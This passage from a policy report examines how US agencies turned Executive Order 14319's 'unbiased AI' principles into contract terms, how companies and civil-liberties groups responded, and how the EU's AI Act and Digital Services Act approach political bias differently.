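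How far a tool falls short of neutrality also matters. Suppose one chatbot refuses 30 percent of requests to criticise the governing party and 5 percent of requests to criticise the opposition, while another refuses 7 percent and 5 percent. Neither treats the parties alike, but the second is clearly more even-handed. The comparison is harder when one tool does better on one measure and worse on another, which the fairness theorems show will often happen. The owner then has to choose a measure and give a reason that people on the side it disadvantages can examine and dispute.

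Rudner wanted scientists to become precise about the value judgements they make, because ignoring those judgements doesn't remove them. Canada's immigration points depend on value judgements as much as ICE's secret scores did, but they come closer to Rudner's ideal because they are published. Would-be immigrants can read them as easily as Canadian voters can, although they can't vote in Canada.

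## What do governments require when they demand neutral AI?

In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), applies to government purchases and doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers. Agencies spent the next 15 months turning the order into contract terms, and their rules differed noticeably.

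### The order and the budget office's memo

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

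The exception narrows the rule considerably. A user who asks for a conservative critique of a carbon tax can get one. A developer can even build in a political judgment, provided users can easily find out about it. Under the order, vendors may meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. The second principle is therefore partly a requirement that models take neutral positions and partly a ban on hiding political judgments from users.

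The exception also leaves out political judgments that officials write into their prompts. When DOGE asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related "at all" to DEI, the political choice was in the question. A model that complied fully with the order could have given the same answers.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues purchasing guidance to other agencies, followed on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must write the principles into every new contract for a language model. They should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

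Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer usually summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

A vendor could supply the first three without mentioning politics. An agency can ask for further information if it wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model.

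| Subject | What an agency can ask about |
|---|---|
| Training | Steps that affect how factual the answers are, work done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with another government's rules |
| Instructions and filters | System prompts, and the kinds of output that filters block |
| Tests | The results and methods of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics |
| Customer controls | Tools for adding instructions, comparing models and showing sources |
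| Resellers' changes | Prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a vendor added to another company's model |

These questions cover most of the settings a developer could use to tilt a model. The biggest gap is the training text. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB does not ask where the data came from. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for agencies to inspect a model for objectives that its answers don't reveal.

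OMB tells agencies to make these terms material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, and if the agency then terminates the contract, the vendor pays for removing the model. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, while the order has no end date.

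### Three agencies, three rules

The Department of Energy went further than the order. Its 8 May 2026 letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, defines neutrality in OMB's words, including the reference to intent. But the attached contract clause says a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. A vendor can therefore breach the clause without intending to. The only exception is for a perspective the user explicitly requests, so telling users about a slant does not excuse it.

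The Department of Energy's contractors must test for political bias, including with paired prompts where feasible, and check again every year. They must also give advance notice of changes to training data, safety policies or filters that are likely to affect neutrality. If they don't fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause does not apply to contracts with outside organisations to run the department's national laboratories.

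Taken literally, a ban on disfavouring any "viewpoint" conflicts with the accuracy requirement in the same clause. Stating that vaccines do not cause autism, for example, disfavours the viewpoint that they do. The department presumably did not mean to protect false claims, but the clause gives no way to distinguish them from protected viewpoints.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy through, moved in the opposite direction. It published two drafts of its clause 552.239-7001 before the final version took effect on 19 October 2026. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned intentional partisan judgments, with no exception for judgments that users could see. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared it with the second draft, from June, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing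 AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. For the final version, this report relies on the description in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
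| Ban on partisan judgments | Yes | Yes, including through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved sources and prompts | Removed |
| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Cost of removing the model after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

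The clause keeps some of its neutrality language. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. According to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), they must also supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. A model could therefore fail a government test for ideological content even though the clause does not forbid it.

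The final clause may not satisfy the order, which tells agencies to write compliance with the principles into each contract. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the retreat shows how unworkable the requirement is. The order still binds every agency, so those that buy through GSA may have to add their own terms.

A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 gave the department's buyers three templates: a form for deciding which documents to demand, wording for requests to vendors, and wording for contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory but that each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk. The same model could therefore be subject to a strict test at the Department of Energy, a duty of reasonable effort under GSA's clause,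 and terms that vary from office to office at the Pentagon.

### What companies and civil liberties groups objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The companies mainly objected to being held responsible for things they do not control. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft also worried about its responsibility for open and third-party models. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models could not meet obligations tied to government data they never receive, so the rule would shut their models out. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) also quotes a contractors' coalition as saying that companies running someone else's model generally cannot "guarantee model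 neutrality".

These companies are right that they can't control how a supplier trained its model, but they can test a model before reselling it, add instructions, or switch suppliers. GSA's final clause roughly reflects this position, requiring "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors and extending obligations only to those that handle government data.

Companies also disliked secret tests. The March draft did not require the government to reveal its benchmarks, and the June draft required this only if the government cited bias as its reason for acting against a contractor. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to use widely available tests instead. Secrecy has an advantage, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the standard contractors had promised to meet, such as how large a gap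 in a model's treatment of left-wing and right-wing requests counts as a failure.

Civil liberties groups reached a similar conclusion for other reasons. In August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three allied groups urged GSA to drop the neutrality requirements, calling them "ill-defined" (EPIC, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the allied groups, accepted that the government should test for bias but told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The law firm Baker Botts gives an example of this in *GSA's New AI Clause*, written about the March draft. State laws increasingly require companies to test AI for bias against demographic groups, and a federal official might treat those tests as forbidden ideology.

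### Three invented vendors

Vendor A sells a chatbot with an unintended political leaning. It fully helps with 95 of 100 requests to argue for Democratic proposals, but with only 80 of 100 matching requests for Republican ones. The order's ban covers judgments that developers encode intentionally, so A probably hasn't broken it. The requirement that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" doesn't mention intent, but it forbids them to "manipulate" answers, which suggests intent. But once an agency reports the gap, A has to correct it or risk losing the contract.

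Vendor B sells a budgeting assistant, instructs it in the system prompt to favour lower public spending, and displays that instruction on the opening screen. The order seems to allow this because the judgment is readily accessible to the user. If an agency put the assistant on a public website without the notice, that defence would probably fail, because the end users would be citizens who had never seen the instruction.

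Vendor C violates the order by secretly training its model to favour one party's tax plans and leaving this out of its documents.

| Vendor | Order and OMB memo | Energy Department's clause | GSA's final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unintended leaning | Probably complies, unless it refuses to fix the gap | Breach | Complies if it made reasonable efforts |
| B: disclosed leaning | Probably complies | Breach | Unclear; a test could flag its answers |
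| C: concealed leaning | Breach | Breach | Breach, at least on factual questions |

C commits the clearest violation but is the hardest to catch. Its own staff write the model card, and they can choose bias tests with few questions about tax. An agency's general test could easily miss a leaning confined to one subject. A routine paired test would expose A, and B discloses its slant to everyone on screen. An agency that relied on vendors' paperwork would therefore tend to penalise the wrong companies. The Energy Department's demand for advance notice of changes would help a little, because C would have to lie about a particular change or leave it out of the notice.

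### Has anyone lost a contract?

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking are "pretty harsh". Hickok found that the administration had not imposed any as of 25 March 2026.

Hickok's main example is Grok. A coalition that included Hickok's own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing outputs that made claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that seemed to cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. The government still kept expanding its use of Grok. It was available on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people, and an 18-month contract signed in September 2025 offered it to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. The versions that agencies use may behave differently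 from the one on X, but the public can't check because the government does not publish its test results.

This is partly because most of the large developers already had contracts when OMB issued its memo, and agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The complaints system is also weak. Hickok notes that users' reports generally go to the vendor, which decides whether to do anything about its own product.

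Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes after the president and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had objected to letting the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The dispute was about how officials may use the models, not their political leaning, but it still showed other vendors how much business they could lose by falling out with the administration.

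### Is the order itself political tuning?

Critics of the order have a strong argument based on its text. The order condemns partisan judgments in general but names only one dogma, DEI, and all three of its examples of bad behaviour concern race or gender. It also defines DEI to include the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how much these concepts explain, so a model's answer about racial wage gaps would favour one side or the other if it left them out or treated them as settled.

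The treatment of Grok adds to the suspicion of selective enforcement, but only weakly, because as far as Hickok could tell, the government had not acted against any vendor. If officials enforce a neutrality rule only against one side's ideas, vendors will learn to favor the other side. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even GSA's reduced wording leaves officials some room to coerce a vendor, though much less than the drafts did.

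The administration's defence starts from its role as a customer. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but should not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says the order aims to protect Americans from ideologically distorted outputs. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, which people of any party could call a factual error. A Republican government also has a fair reason to raise the subject because there is evidence that most chatbots lean somewhat left of the American centre.

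Other parts of the order also support the defence. The ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides, vendors can choose their own methods, and disclosure can be enough. A government also has more freedom in choosing its own tools than in judging other people's work. Judge McMahon's ruling against the government for cancelling the humanities grants concerned the scholars' own speech, so her reasoning may not apply to software that an agency buys for its staff.

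If a later Democratic president reissued the order with only "DEI" changed to "free-market fundamentalism", many people who support the present order would call the new one political, and they would be right. Both versions would contain the same general rule against hidden partisan judgments and differ only in the dogma they name, so the charge of political tuning is fair against that part of the order. OMB's memo is easier to defend because it leaves out the named dogma, although the order that names it remains in force.

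Researchers would need to test versions of a model from before and after its vendor accepted the new terms to learn whether the order has changed its answers. A company that sells to both the government and the public might adjust one model for everybody because maintaining two costs more.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union does not require AI to be politically neutral. Its AI Act instead treats some systems as high-risk, including those intended to influence how people vote, assess the risk posed by individual migrants, or help decide who gets public benefits. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, document how the system works, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. A chatbot does not fall into the election category just because it answers questions about candidates.

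These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Another law, the Digital Services Act, already covers risks to elections on the largest platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess how their services, including their ranking algorithms, could harm elections and public debate. They must then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. Regulators could, for example, scrutinize the effects of X's feed even if nobody at the company intended a slant.

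European law focuses on possible harm, while the American order focuses on a model's output and its developer's intent, and China's rules prescribe a political outlook. The American and European approaches can conflict. OMB lets agencies ask whether a vendor has changed a model to comply with a foreign government's regulation, so changes made to comply with European law could draw questions from American agencies.

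Neither approach would clearly have covered ICE's detention tool. The American order applies to language models, and the Energy Department's letter generally excludes systems that run entirely on human-written rules. The EU's definition of AI has a similar exclusion, so its high-risk duties might not apply to a points table for assessing migrants, even though they would apply to a machine-learning system doing the same job.
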